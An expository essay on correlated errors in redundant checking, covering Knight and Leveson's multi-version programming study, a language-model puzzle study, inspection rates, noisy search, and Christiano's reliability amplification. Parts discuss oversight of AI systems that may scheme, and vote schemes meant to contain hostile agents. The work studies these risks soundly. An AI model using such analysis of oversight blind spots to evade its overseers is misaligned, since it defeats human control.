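People noticed shared errors long before electronic computers. Astronomers and navigators relied on printed tables calculated by hand. According to *Automatic Computation*, the science writer Dionysius Lardner counted over 3,700 acknowledged errors in 40 volumes of these tables. In *The calculating engine*, his 1834 article on Charles Babbage's calculating machines, Lardner wrote that people working separately often made exactly the same error, so a false result could show the agreement expected only of a true one. For one star catalogue, two people did the calculations separately and a third checked them. The astronomer Francis Baily still suspected an error in one star's position, but when he recalculated it, he at first got the same result.

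Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested on a larger scale whether people working separately make mistakes independently. They asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the project with one another, and all worked from the same specification, which the researchers had corrected after an earlier experiment. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they had tested extensively.

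Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and a particular program from California failed on all of them too. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one.

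About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding could change the result in borderline cases. Others tested whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 180° if that point lies between the other two and 0° if it lies at one end. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either mistake. When they asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. The most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

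Voting would have worked well even though the failures were not independent. A single program failed on about 700 tests per million on average. The published counts imply that at least two of three randomly chosen programs would fail together on about 37 per million, so a vote of three would have cut the failure rate by a factor of about 19. If failures had been independent, the rate would have fallen to about one per million. Difficulty therefore varied a great deal between tests, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, but none of the million tests caused more than eight of the 27 programs to fail, so a majority vote of all 27 would never have been wrong.

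A vote of three would have met the budget of one error in 20,000 steps, but only because the individual programs were about 14 times as reliable as a judge with a 1% error rate. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for other applications. Proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused some of them of misdescribing it.

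### Hard steps in a simple puzzle

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested language models on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle that looks no harder than the Towers of Hanoi but produced questions that were hard in the strict sense. The board is a row of cells with n red checkers on the left, n blue ones on the right and one empty cell between them, and the aim is to swap the two colours. Checkers can only move forward, by sliding into the empty cell or by jumping over one checker of the other colour. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, and the researchers gave the models a complete strategy.

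In one condition, the model answered each step once, seeing only the current board. In another, a lead-by-three vote decided each step, as in Meyerson and colleagues' experiment. The table gives the share of 50 runs in which each model made every move correctly. The last column is for LEAD, the researchers' own method.

| Model | n | Moves | One answer per step | Lead of three votes | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
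| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 255 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
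| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 288 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the 288-move puzzle in 96% of runs and the 255-move puzzle in none. A constant error rate per step cannot explain this, because longer puzzles would then always be harder. The error rate was near zero on most steps, but the model got a few steps wrong more than half the time, and it was almost certain to fail a puzzle that contained one of them. In the Towers of Hanoi, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate did not exceed 8% on any step with up to 12 disks, so voting could correct the errors.

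The lead-by-k formula gives a rough estimate of how hard these steps were. If a single step caused nearly all of o4-mini's failures at n = 12, its 16% success rate with a lead of three means that the model got that step right about 37% of the time. On that assumption, requiring a lead of ten would have lowered the success rate to 0.4%.

The models mostly chose the right move and then copied the board wrongly. In long blocks of identical checkers, o4-mini tended to drop one and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. On each of two especially difficult steps, 50 samples from o4-mini produced only two different boards, so the wrong votes had little chance to split, whereas they did split at step 10,241 of the Towers of Hanoi.

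LEAD (Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition) first samples the model's next move several times and accepts it if all the samples agree. If they disagree, the model works out the next eight moves from both the current board and the previous one. The system discards any sequence that contradicts a move it has already accepted, then takes a lead-by-three vote among the remaining sequences' moves for the current step. At n = 15, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right about half the time when it started at that step, 74% of the time when it started one step earlier, and every time when it started two steps earlier.

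Looking ahead therefore removed many of the hard steps, although the models and the puzzle stayed the same. But it slightly lowered o4-mini's average accuracy on single steps, and Qwen3-235B did worse with LEAD than with plain voting at n = 14. LEAD can also miss the most consistent errors, because it looks ahead only when samples disagree. If a model gives a particular wrong answer half the time, 13 samples would all agree on it only about once in 8,000 tries, but if it gives that answer 90% of the time, they would all agree in about a quarter of tries. LEAD would then accept the wrong answer without looking ahead.

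### Correlated evidence near the root

Near the root of a tree about a policy or a scientific question, judges have to combine uncertain answers, and they can make mistakes in doing so even if every answer reports its own uncertainty correctly. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, discusses this problem in research on whether a new AI system is scheming, which it defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Suppose ten research papers each provide evidence that the system is not scheming. The combined evidence is strong if the papers are independent, but if they all rely on the same false theory of how AI systems behave, all ten can be wrong.

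Suppose ten papers each have a 10% chance of reaching the wrong conclusion. If their errors are independent, all ten are wrong one time in ten billion. If half of each paper's risk comes from one shared assumption, all ten are wrong about 5% of the time. Each paper is equally reliable in both cases, so a judge who sees only the ten conclusions and their error rates cannot tell which case applies.

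The paper identifies three sources of such correlations. AI systems doing the research may share weights and training data, human reviewers may have the same biases, and different studies may use the same methods and concepts. It argues that existing oversight protocols, including iterated amplification, have no good way to recombine correlated answers. Selecting a few key studies would make the answers easier to combine, but someone would have to judge correctly which studies matter most.

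The paper also points out that groups of studies can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated, and the same can be true of a panel of judges. Suppose five judges each err on 1% of steps, and any two of them err together on exactly 0.01%, as independence would predict. It could still be that whenever any two judges err together, a third does too, and testing the judges in pairs would not reveal this. The majority would then be wrong on 0.033% of steps, and the chance of at least one wrong majority in 1,000 steps would be 28%, compared with 1% if the errors were fully independent.

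Training can make shared errors more common. When people train an AI system by rewarding answers they approve of, the errors that remain tend to be ones people don't notice. A judge who catches 99% of ordinary errors may therefore catch a much smaller share of a trained model's errors, and other judges with the same blind spots will miss the same ones.

### Making judges err on different questions

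If more judges of the same kind don't help, a designer can look for judges who are misled by different questions. Suppose a judge using method A errs on a given question with probability θ_A, and one using method B with probability θ_B. If they work separately, then

P(both err) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same questions are difficult for both methods. It is negative if questions that are difficult for one method are easy for the other, and two judges using these methods then err together less often than independent judges would. Lardner already recommended that separate people calculate the same table by different methods.

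The methods have to differ a great deal for this to be enough in a large tree. Suppose methods A and B each always mislead judges on 1% of questions and never on the rest. If the two sets don't overlap, every error produces a disagreement, and a task of 1,000 steps will have about 20 disagreements that someone can settle in another way. If method B also misleads judges on one in 20 of the questions where method A does, both fail on 0.05% of steps, and the task fails 39% of the time even if someone settles every disagreement correctly. To keep the failure rate to 5%, the overlap can be no more than about one in 200.

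Judges left to choose their own methods will probably still make some of the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson's students could choose their own algorithms and reference books, and half the faults still involved more than one program. According to a formal model by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), minor differences in the conditions under which people write software would do little to prevent such faults. Knight and Leveson suggested learning from hardware designers, who look for ways that all copies of a part could fail together and then change the design to avoid them. For a tree of judgments, this would mean collecting questions that have misled whole panels and finding out why.

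Cost used to be a major objection to such redundancy. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made it much cheaper to write several versions of a program, and people have begun experimenting with this again. But if the same model writes all the versions, it may repeat the same mistakes in each of them.

Using different models may help more. Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard steps in Checkers Jumping differed considerably from one model to another, and suggested combining models. If no step were hard for more than one of three models, a vote among them would usually succeed where three samples from any one model fail. With people, one can similarly choose judges with different training, such as a bus driver and an accountant for a question about a transit budget. This approach is less promising when the question itself is misleading.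 Students from two universities forgot the same geometric case, and a driver and an accountant may both believe the same false figure from a newspaper.

Rewording a question can turn a consistent error into a visible disagreement. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a program could measure the angle at any of three points to check whether they lie on a line, so someone could run the same program three times, using a different point each time. If the points lie on a line, the angle is 180° at the middle point and 0° at the other two. A program that overlooks the 180° case would be wrong only once, so the majority would be right. A program that overlooks the 0° case would be wrong twice, so the majority would be wrong, but the disagreement would at least alert someone to the problem.

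The same approach could help with biases such as the tendency of Ought's judges to believe the claims they read. If some judges receive a claim and others receive its opposite, both groups will tend to say yes, and the contradiction will be easy to spot. Rewording does not help if every version of the question leaves out the same crucial fact, as when judges compare two depots without knowing that one stands on a flood plain.

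When judges make the same mistake because they have seen too little, they need more context. If Ought's judges had seen the whole review, they could have looked for missing evidence, whereas extra judges with the same excerpts might well have overlooked it too. But a judge who reads more takes longer and may pick up a mistaken assumption from other parts of the tree. LEAD limits the extra work by widening the context only after a disagreement. However, it also requires each sequence to agree with the moves it has already accepted, so looking ahead cannot undo an accepted move that is wrong.

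## Checking finished steps and going back

Neither LEAD nor voting includes a step for revisiting settled questions. People who do long tasks by hand usually review their finished work, correct what looks wrong, and look for an earlier mistake when a later result makes no sense.

### The errors that a check leaves

Suppose a checker accepts or rejects each finished step. The checker rejects a wrong answer with probability c, the catch rate, and a right answer with probability f, the false-alarm rate. Someone redoes each rejected step from scratch, with the same error rate ε, until an answer passes.

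On any one attempt, a wrong answer passes with probability ε(1 − c) and a right one with probability (1 − ε)(1 − f). Only the answer that passes counts, so the chance that it is wrong is

remaining error = ε(1 − c) / [ε(1 − c) + (1 − ε)(1 − f)].

If ε is 1%, c is 60% and f is 5%, one check leaves an error rate of 0.42%. Each further check multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by (1 − c)/(1 − f), here 0.42, as long as the checkers miss errors independently of one another and of the worker. The next table assumes that every checker must accept the answer.

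| Checks per step | Remaining error | At least one error in 1,000 steps | Average attempts per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | over 99.9% | 1 |
| 1 | 0.42% | 99% | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.075% | 53% | 1.18 |
| 5 | 0.013% | 13% | 1.31 |
| 6 | 0.0056% | 5.5% | 1.37 |
| 7 | 0.0024% | 2.3% | 1.45 |

Meeting the budget of one error in 20,000 steps takes seven checks. Counting repeated attempts, that is about ten judgments per step, while a lead-by-three vote needs about three and leaves fewer errors. A fresh answer is a much better check than an inspection that catches 60% of errors, because a second judge who answers a yes-or-no question independently disagrees with a wrong answer 99% of the time and with a right one 1% of the time. With c = 99% and f = 1%, the formula gives an error rate of one in 9,802, the same as a lead-by-two vote.

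Inspection can still be worthwhile if reading an answer is much quicker than producing one, or if two answers are hard to compare. It can also work on hard questions, where voting fails. Suppose 60% of judges get a question wrong, but checkers catch 60% of the wrong answers and reject only 5% of the right ones. One check lowers the error rate from 60% to 39%, and seven checks lower it to 0.35%. A check helps whenever checkers are more likely to reject a wrong answer to that question than a right one. This is plausible when a right answer is easier to recognise than to find, as with a route through a maze.

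However, redoing the work helps only if it produces a different answer. If the worker makes the same mistake every time, a checker who catches 60% of mistakes will accept it within an average of 2.5 attempts. Two independent checkers both reject a right answer only once in 400 cases, so it is better to stop after two rejections and send the question to a different kind of judge.

The amount of work each check covers also matters. Under the series rule, a subtree of 111 steps with a 1% error rate gives a wrong answer 67% of the time. If a checker sees only the subtree's final answer and has the whole subtree redone after each rejection, the error rate falls only to 46%.

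### How many errors inspectors find

The catch rate of 60% comes from experiments on spreadsheets and computer code. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Panko had 60 students search a spreadsheet for eight errors he had planted. They first worked alone and then met in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%.

If the three members of a group had missed errors independently, together they would have found 95%. In their meetings, the groups only pooled the errors their members had already found, and one group lost an error that a member had reported. Almost all the errors missing from the groups' lists were therefore ones that every member had overlooked. This happened more often than expected by chance because some errors were harder to see than others.

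The two percentages would result if, for example, 16% of the errors were invisible to everyone and each inspector found 75% of the rest. No number of inspectors could then find more than 84%. In a tree with a 1% error rate, about 0.16% of steps would stay wrong, and a task of 1,000 steps would fail 80% of the time under the series rule. The seven checks in the table are enough only if every error is equally easy to see.

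Extra inspectors are still useful. In *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing* (2006), Panko reports that the groups' gain came mainly from the errors hardest to detect. He expects lower catch rates on more complex spreadsheets, since his was simple and the students had to spend the full 45 minutes on it. In studies of code, inspectors found fewer errors when they worked faster or when the piece of code was too long. Short steps should therefore help inspectors in a decomposition tree, as long as the error is visible within the step.

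In one experiment Panko reviews, experienced spreadsheet developers worked faster than others but found almost exactly the same share of errors. Even with spelling mistakes, people catch only 75% to 90%.

Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, gives lower figures for code. In an experiment by Johnson and Tjahjono, individuals found 23% of planted errors and teams of three found 44%, again less than the 54% expected if members found errors independently. In industry, one round of team inspection typically removes 60% to 80% of errors, and several rounds of testing lower the share of faulty lines from 2–5% to 0.1–0.3%. That is still 20 to 60 times the per-step budget for 1,000 steps. In one survey of 84 software projects, testing took 27% to 34% of the effort.

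Accuracy does not depend much on the assumed false-alarm rate of 5%. At 20%, one check would leave an error rate of 0.50% instead of 0.42%. False alarms mostly create extra work. With the values in the table, about eight out of nine answers that the first checker rejects are right. This is plausible, since most of the issues that Powell and colleagues raised in their spreadsheet audit turned out not to be errors.

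### Going back when something does not fit

Some mistakes become apparent a step or two later, without a separate inspection. The standard example is finding a number's place in a sorted list. Binary search compares the number with the middle entry, discards the half where it cannot be, and repeats, so a million entries take about 20 comparisons. After one wrong comparison, the search stays in the wrong half. If 1% of comparisons are wrong, the search ends in the wrong place 18% of the time.

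Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994), in *Computing with Noisy Information*, describe a search that can recover. The searcher keeps an interval where the number should be, and makes a fixed number of moves:

1. Compare the number with both ends of the current interval.
2. If it seems to lie outside, go back to the larger interval that the current one came from.
3. If it seems to lie inside, compare it with the middle entry and move to the half that the reply indicates.
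4. If the interval is too small to divide, count one confirmation instead. A failed test later removes one confirmation, and the searcher leaves the interval only when none are left.

Suppose the list is 2, 5, 7 and the number is 6. The searcher compares 6 with 5, gets the wrong reply that 6 is smaller, and moves to the interval up to 5. There, the searcher tests the ends of the interval and compares 6 with 5 again. This time the reply is right, so the searcher goes back to the start. The searcher then compares 6 with 5 once more and moves to the numbers above 5, where a comparison with 7 narrows the search to the interval between 5 and 7. Each later successful test adds a confirmation of that interval.

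A wrong move puts the searcher one step further from the goal, but a later right move makes up for it, so the searcher never has to find out which reply was wrong. Feige and colleagues assume that each move is right at least two thirds of the time, if necessary after repeating comparisons. The searcher then gets at least a third of a step closer per move on average, so the number of moves grows only in proportion to the depth of the search.

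At a 1% error rate, a move with three comparisons goes wrong at most about 3% of the time. In a search of a million entries, 32 moves, or up to 96 comparisons, are enough to bring the chance of a wrong result below one in 20,000. A lead-by-three vote on each of the 20 original comparisons meets the same target with about 61. Backtracking takes fewer comparisons than voting only when a search has more than about 50 levels, because the required lead then rises to four. Some chains of steps are that long, though no real list is long enough to need that many levels.

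Better strategies come close to the cost of a search without errors. *Noisy searching* (2021) explains the limit in terms of information. Locating one of n positions takes log₂ n bits, and a reply that is wrong with probability p provides at most 1 − H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At p = 1%, that is 0.92 bits, so a search needs about 9% more questions. For a million entries, this means 22 questions instead of 20, plus a few to make the result nearly certain. To approach this limit, the searcher keeps a probability for every position, updates it after each reply, and asks the question that splits the total probability most evenly.

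Going back can also protect a whole conversation. In the 1990s, Leonard Schulman proved that two parties can carry out any exchange of messages over a noisy line, with very little risk of failure, if they send a constant factor more symbols. Each symbol depends on everything its sender has sent so far, so a misunderstanding eventually shows up as a mismatch, and the parties return to the point where they last agreed. This method, called interactive coding, corrects errors on the line but assumes that the parties make no mistakes themselves, so it would not correct a judge who reads a question correctly and answers it wrongly.

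### Why some questions cost more to protect

Feige and colleagues compared how many questions various tasks need with and without errors. The table shows how those numbers grow with the number of inputs, N, for a fixed acceptable chance of failure, ignoring constant factors.

| Task | Without errors | With errors |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a place in a sorted list | log N | log N |
| Sorting | N log N | N log N |
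| Finding the largest input | N | N |
| Deciding whether any input is yes | N | N |
| Deciding whether most inputs are yes | N | N log N |
| Deciding whether the number of yes inputs is odd or even | N | N log N |

The extra logarithm comes from protecting every reply against error. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether any of 1,000 bus stops lies in a flood zone, and 1% of replies are wrong. If none does, asking once about each stop produces about ten false alarms. The inspector can instead ask again only about stops that got a yes, dropping a stop as soon as it has more noes than yeses and accepting it once yeses lead by three. This takes about 1,020 questions in total and lowers the chance of any false alarm to 0.1%. If exactly one stop is in a flood zone, the inspector misses it about 1% of the time.

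If the inspector instead needs to know whether the number of such stops is odd or even, one wrong reply about any stop reverses the result, so "no" replies must be checked as carefully as "yes" replies. A lead-by-three vote on all 1,000 stops takes about 3,060 questions and gives the wrong result 0.1% of the time. The required lead grows with the number of stops.

Recent work has replaced these orders of growth with precise numbers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, proved that deciding whether any of n inputs is yes, or finding the largest of n numbers, takes on average about

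n ln(1/δ) / [(1 − 2p) ln((1 − p)/p)]

questions, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The result is exact in the limit of small δ. With p and δ both at 1%, it gives 1.02 questions per input, the same as in the bus-stop example.

*Noisy Computing of the Threshold Function* (Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024) covers the question of whether at least k of n inputs are yes. Its formula has ln(m/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), where m is the smaller of k and n − k + 1. In one of the paper's examples, the bounds of Feige and colleagues had put the number of questions needed between 0.05 and 434 times n ln n, and the new result put it at 2.52 times n ln n. The paper's lower bound was up to a factor of two too low when k is close to half of n, as in a majority vote, and Gu and colleagues closed that gap. For a majority of 1,000 inputs with p and δ at 1%, the formula gives about 2.4 questions per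 input.

Gu, Li and Xu (2026) proved in *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions* that every yes-or-no rule with total influence I (the average number of inputs that could each change the result) needs at least a constant times I log I questions. Rules that pass many errors up the tree therefore also need many questions to protect them. Some rules need many more questions than this minimum.

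The savings depend on choosing each question based on earlier replies. *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that finding a place among K sorted entries takes on the order of log K questions if the searcher can adapt, but on the order of K if the searcher must write all the questions beforehand. A decomposition tree with a fixed plan has the same disadvantage, so its judges should be able to ask follow-up questions about the replies that would decide the result.

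### When asking again gives the same answer

Repeating a question helps only if the answers vary independently. In the search for 6, the searcher discovered the wrong reply by comparing 6 with 5 a second time. If that comparison came out wrong every time, the test would never fail, and the searcher would settle in the wrong interval.

*An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025) deals with comparisons that always give the same reply, right or wrong. Its search also backs up when no smaller interval seems to fit, but each test compares the number with several entries beyond both ends of an interval, and the next test uses entries further out. Repeating a comparison would only repeat a wrong reply, but comparisons with other entries can contradict it. However, this search finds only the number's approximate place. People could use a similar method to rank projects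 by cost. If a judge always wrongly says that a new project costs more than one particular neighbour in the ranking, comparisons with other projects of about the same cost may reveal the error.

Errors can also be correlated without repeating exactly. *Local Search with Correlated Randomness* (Xu, 2026) studies the backtracking search when any sequence of right and wrong replies can have a probability of up to P^s, where P is its probability if errors were independent. Errors are independent when s = 1, and a smaller s allows stronger dependence. For example, if errors are independent and occur 1% of the time, ten wrong replies in a row have a probability of 10⁻²⁰. With s = 0.55, that probability can be as high as 10⁻¹¹.

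Xu proved that a version of the search still reaches any desired reliability if s is above a certain level, about 0.55 for an error rate of 1%. At that level, the average number of questions may grow with the cube of the search depth. With any fixed margin above it, the number again grows in proportion to the depth. Starting over does not make the later replies independent, because they still come from the same dependent sequence, just as a tired judge who restarts a task is still tired.

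### Tasks that reveal their own mistakes

Arithmetic offers many consistency tests. An accountant can add a table by rows and by columns and compare the totals. Casting out nines checks a multiplication by comparing remainders after division by nine. It catches about eight in nine random errors and, if done correctly, never rejects a right answer. If a worker errs on 1% of multiplications, checking the remainders for 7, 9 and 11 lowers the rate to about 0.0015%, well within the per-step budget. But such tests also miss some errors. Casting out nines never catches two swapped digits, because the swap always changes the number by a multiple of nine.

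Code and proofs can be tested in other ways. A programmer can run a program on cases with known results, and a mathematician can try a lemma on small examples or derive the result in a second way. When a test fails, they can go back to an earlier step without knowing where the mistake is. Judges can cross-check a cost estimate for a transit line in a similar way if one group adds up the costs by district and another by type of work.

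Calculations do not always come with a test, however. Panko notes that people rarely have a way to check a spreadsheet's result other than the spreadsheet itself. Software testers call this the oracle problem. Someone who tests a program for opening customer accounts can look up whether the new account exists, but a forecast of next year's profit has no obvious check. People also tend to choose test values that are likely to confirm their work.

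Value judgments offer much less to check. If a judge decides that two years of roadworks are an acceptable price for a faster tram, no later measurement will show that this was a mistake. Judges can at least look for contradictions among their preferences. Suppose the right order of three designs is A, B, C, and a judge compares them in pairs. If the judge gets only the comparison of A and C wrong, the результат is a contradiction, because the judge then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the only mistake is in comparing A with B, or B with C, the resulting order is wrong but consistent. The test catches only one of the three single mistakes, and it doesn't show which comparison to change. It also can't be used on a judgment that nobody compares with anything else.

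## Christiano's reliability amplification for open-ended answers

A majority vote works only when answers match, and going back to an earlier step works only when a later one contradicts it. Open-ended questions may not meet either condition. Three good planners asked how to improve a city's buses may give three different but sound answers. In October 2016, Christiano proposed reliability amplification, a way for agents to vote on such answers.

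An agent here is a person or a trained model that makes decisions, and it is benign if it does not work against its user. Christiano asks whether a designer can combine agents drawn from a mostly benign pool into a group that is benign more often than a single agent and about as capable. In his simplified model, each draw yields a benign agent with probability 1 − ε and otherwise a hostile one, which works against the user on every question.

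### Three agents and an approval vote

For a single decision, the scheme has five steps:

1. Draw three agents independently from the pool.
2. Let them discuss the question for a while.
3. Have each agent propose an action.
4. Have each agent approve or reject each of the three proposals.
5. Choose at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

When ε is 1%, all three agents are benign 97% of the time, and any proposal they choose is benign too. If two or three are hostile, Christiano treats the decision as lost, but the probability of this is only 3ε² − 2ε³, or 0.03%. In the remaining 2.9% of cases exactly one agent is hostile, and the result depends on the vote. If r is the chance that the hostile proposal then wins, the group fails with probability

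3ε(1 − ε)²r + 3ε² − 2ε³.

Choosing one of the three proposals at random makes r one third, and the group is no more reliable than a single agent. If the two benign agents always recognise each other's proposals as good, r is zero and the group fails 0.03% of the time. Christiano writes this best case as ε → O(ε²), meaning the new failure rate is at most a constant times ε². But if r stays fixed above zero, the first term dominates when ε is small, and the failure rate is about 3rε. With r at 10%, a 1% failure rate falls only to 0.32%. Christiano thought a proportional improvement like this more likely than the best case.

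A group can also act as one member of a larger group of three. If r stays at 10%, five rounds of grouping reduce the failure rate to 0.003%, within the budget of one error in 20,000, but require 243 agents. If r is zero, two rounds with nine agents are more than enough.

Simply counting approvals improves reliability only if agents recognise good proposals well above chance, although Christiano hoped that any noticeable advantage would produce a noticeable gain. Suppose each agent approves its own proposal, the hostile agent approves nothing else, and each benign agent independently judges each of the other two proposals correctly with probability a. At a = 90%, the hostile proposal wins 8% of the time, and the group's failure rate is 0.26%. If the benign agents only guess, the hostile proposal wins 56% of the time, because both benign agents can approve it, while each good proposal can get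 only one approval besides its author's. The group fails less often than a single agent only if a is above about 68%.

Fresh judges could make use of a weaker advantage. If each judge independently picks the better of two proposals 55% of the time, a majority of 101 judges picks it 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 judges picks it 99.9% of the time.

*Truth-tracking via Approval Voting* (2021) treats honest voters' approvals as noisy evidence of the truth and gives more weight to ballots that approve fewer options. Rules of this kind beat standard approval voting on three image-labelling datasets. They could backfire in Christiano's scheme, because the hostile agent approves only its own proposal and its ballot would get the most weight.

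### Plans that only one agent understands

A series of decisions is harder to protect from errors. Suppose three planners want to improve the buses, one by running a few frequent main lines, another by adding minibuses on demand, and the third by reserving lanes. Each has a sensible first step in mind. If the group votes for one, only the planner who proposed it may know how to continue. The group then depends on that planner for every later decision, and the other two cannot take over if that planner fails.

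Christiano's remedy is for the agents to work out a plan together that any of them can continue. It would also be enough for each pair of agents to share such a plan, provided the third could settle any later dispute between them. Agents can share a plan this way only if they can explain the reasons behind it. This was easy in Meyerson and colleagues' Towers of Hanoi experiment, because the instructions contained the whole strategy and the position of the disks determined the next move. An experienced planner would find it much harder to explain their sense of which neighbourhoods will accept a new route.

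Christiano included the approval vote in the code for ALBA, an early version of his overall approach. He then moved the problem from his list of things that "will fail" to the list of things that need improvement.

### What makes this harder than ordinary redundancy

Christiano names three ways in which his problem is harder than running a calculation three times and taking the majority. The first is that there may be many acceptable answers. In his example, each agent picks at random from 100 answers, of which 99 are good and one is bad. Three agents all give different answers 97% of the time, so a majority rarely forms. Waiting for a repeated answer doesn't help either, because all 100 answers are equally likely and the first to recur is still the bad one 1% of the time. If agents with good answers cannot agree with one another or recognise the bad answer, no procedure can reduce the failure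 rate below 1%.

Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*. They consider a proposer that picks at random among M possible actions, all sound except one. A selector that has no information about which action is bad cannot do reliably better than chance, however many proposals it is given. Christiano's example is the case where M = 100.

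Theorems about ordinary voting exclude the problem by assumption. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that a vote for the most common answer protects a chain of n steps if the correct answer is more probable than each wrong one by at least γ. With A possible wrong answers and an acceptable failure rate δ, it is enough to take

2γ⁻² ln(An/δ)

samples per step. In Christiano's example each good answer is exactly as probable as the bad one, so γ is zero and no number of samples is enough. Discussion could change that. If it led 30% of agents to settle on one good answer while 10% chose the only bad one, γ would be 0.2. The formula then gives about 500 samples per step for a 95% chance of success over 1,000 steps. This is a cautious bound, and the real number would be lower.

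The second difference is that the agents need roughly equal abilities. At ε = 1%, only 1% of single agents are hostile, but about 3% of groups include a hostile agent. Even if that agent cannot get its own proposal accepted, it can tip the vote between the two benign proposals. Benign agents of similar ability can counter this by choosing the better of the two, but a much more capable opponent may see a flaw in one that they miss. If the hostile agent can cause a bad result in more than about a third of the groups it joins, a single agent is safer than a group.

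Finally, discussion takes time. If each agent has a day and spends the afternoon criticising other proposals, it has only the morning to develop its own. Christiano did not know whether the benefits would make up for this. In the formula above, if r is zero, haste could raise each agent's failure rate from 1% to 5.9% before the group did worse than one unhurried agent. If r is 10%, the limit is 2.7%. These limits cover only reliability, and the group's best proposal may also be worse than what a single agent could have produced in a full day.

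### The race between capability and reliability

A decomposition tree makes agents more capable but, as in the ten-decision example, less reliable. Christiano calls the first effect capability amplification. Voting does the reverse. Suppose a round of capability amplification adds Δ′ to capability and multiplies the failure rate by R′, while a round of reliability amplification subtracts Δ from capability and divides the failure rate by R. It takes log R′ / log R rounds of the second to undo the lost reliability from one round of the first, at a cost in capability of Δ log R′ / log R. Both can improve over time only if this cost is less than Δ′, or

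Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

As an invented example, suppose that combining ten decisions adds five units of capability and multiplies failures by ten, while each vote removes one unit and divides failures by three. Restoring reliability then takes about 2.1 votes, which leaves a net gain of 2.9 units. If each vote removed three units instead, the agent would lose 6.3 units and end up less capable than it began. Nobody has a unit of capability that would let them check whether the gain exceeds the loss for real agents. Christiano considered it quite plausible, but not certain, that it does.

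The best case, ε → O(ε²), would make it much easier for voting to remove failures faster than combining decisions adds them, because R then grows as ε shrinks. A vote of three divides a 1% failure rate by about 33, and a 0.1% failure rate by about 330. Combining ten decisions multiplies failures by only about ten in either case. Christiano concludes that if ε starts low enough, reliability can improve faster than combining decisions erodes it, even with the extra rounds needed to make up for the capability lost to voting.

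How low the failure rate must start depends on whether agents vote before or after combining decisions. An agent with a 1% failure rate that first combines ten decisions fails 9.6% of the time. A perfect vote among three such agents lowers this only to 2.6%, and another cycle raises it to 13%. If the agents vote on each decision before combining them, the rate falls to 0.3% after one cycle and about 0.03% after two. Voting first, as Christiano's code does, works for starting rates below about 3.5%, while combining first requires a starting rate below about 0.35%.

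With an imperfect vote, the margin mostly disappears. If r is 10%, one vote divides the failure rate by three, but combining ten decisions multiplies it by ten. Two rounds of voting per decision, which take nine agents, barely keep the failure rate at 1%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a broader objection of this kind in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, where he writes that he cannot see any concrete setup, with all the variables fixed at once, in which the whole scheme works. Fixing them one at a time is not enough, because changing one can change another. Longer discussions, for instance, might lower r, but they also raise Δ.

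### Training a model on the tree's answers

In each round of iterated amplification, Christiano and colleagues train the model on answers that copies of it helped produce. Whether a mistake persists depends on its cause and on what the training rewards.

If an estimator's costs are too high on some days and too low on others, a model trained to minimise its average squared error learns something close to the average, so most of these errors cancel. If the estimator always forgets inflation, the model's estimates will leave it out too. Similarly, when judges choose between answers, a model that gives the most common answer to similar questions drops occasional slips but keeps the mistakes that most judges make. A model that samples answers in proportion to how often they appear in its training data reproduces both kinds of error.

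Removing the slips leaves mostly errors that every copy of the model makes, so the model may be more accurate on average but gain little from a vote among its copies.

*Augur* (2026), which describes a system for simulating how people react to product and policy changes, argues that AI judges lose their independence when they are trained on the same source. It reports that a measure it treats as a sign of this loss rose from 10% to 70% over successive rounds of fine-tuning. Accuracy on outcomes did not change correspondingly, so a designer who tracked only accuracy could have missed the loss.

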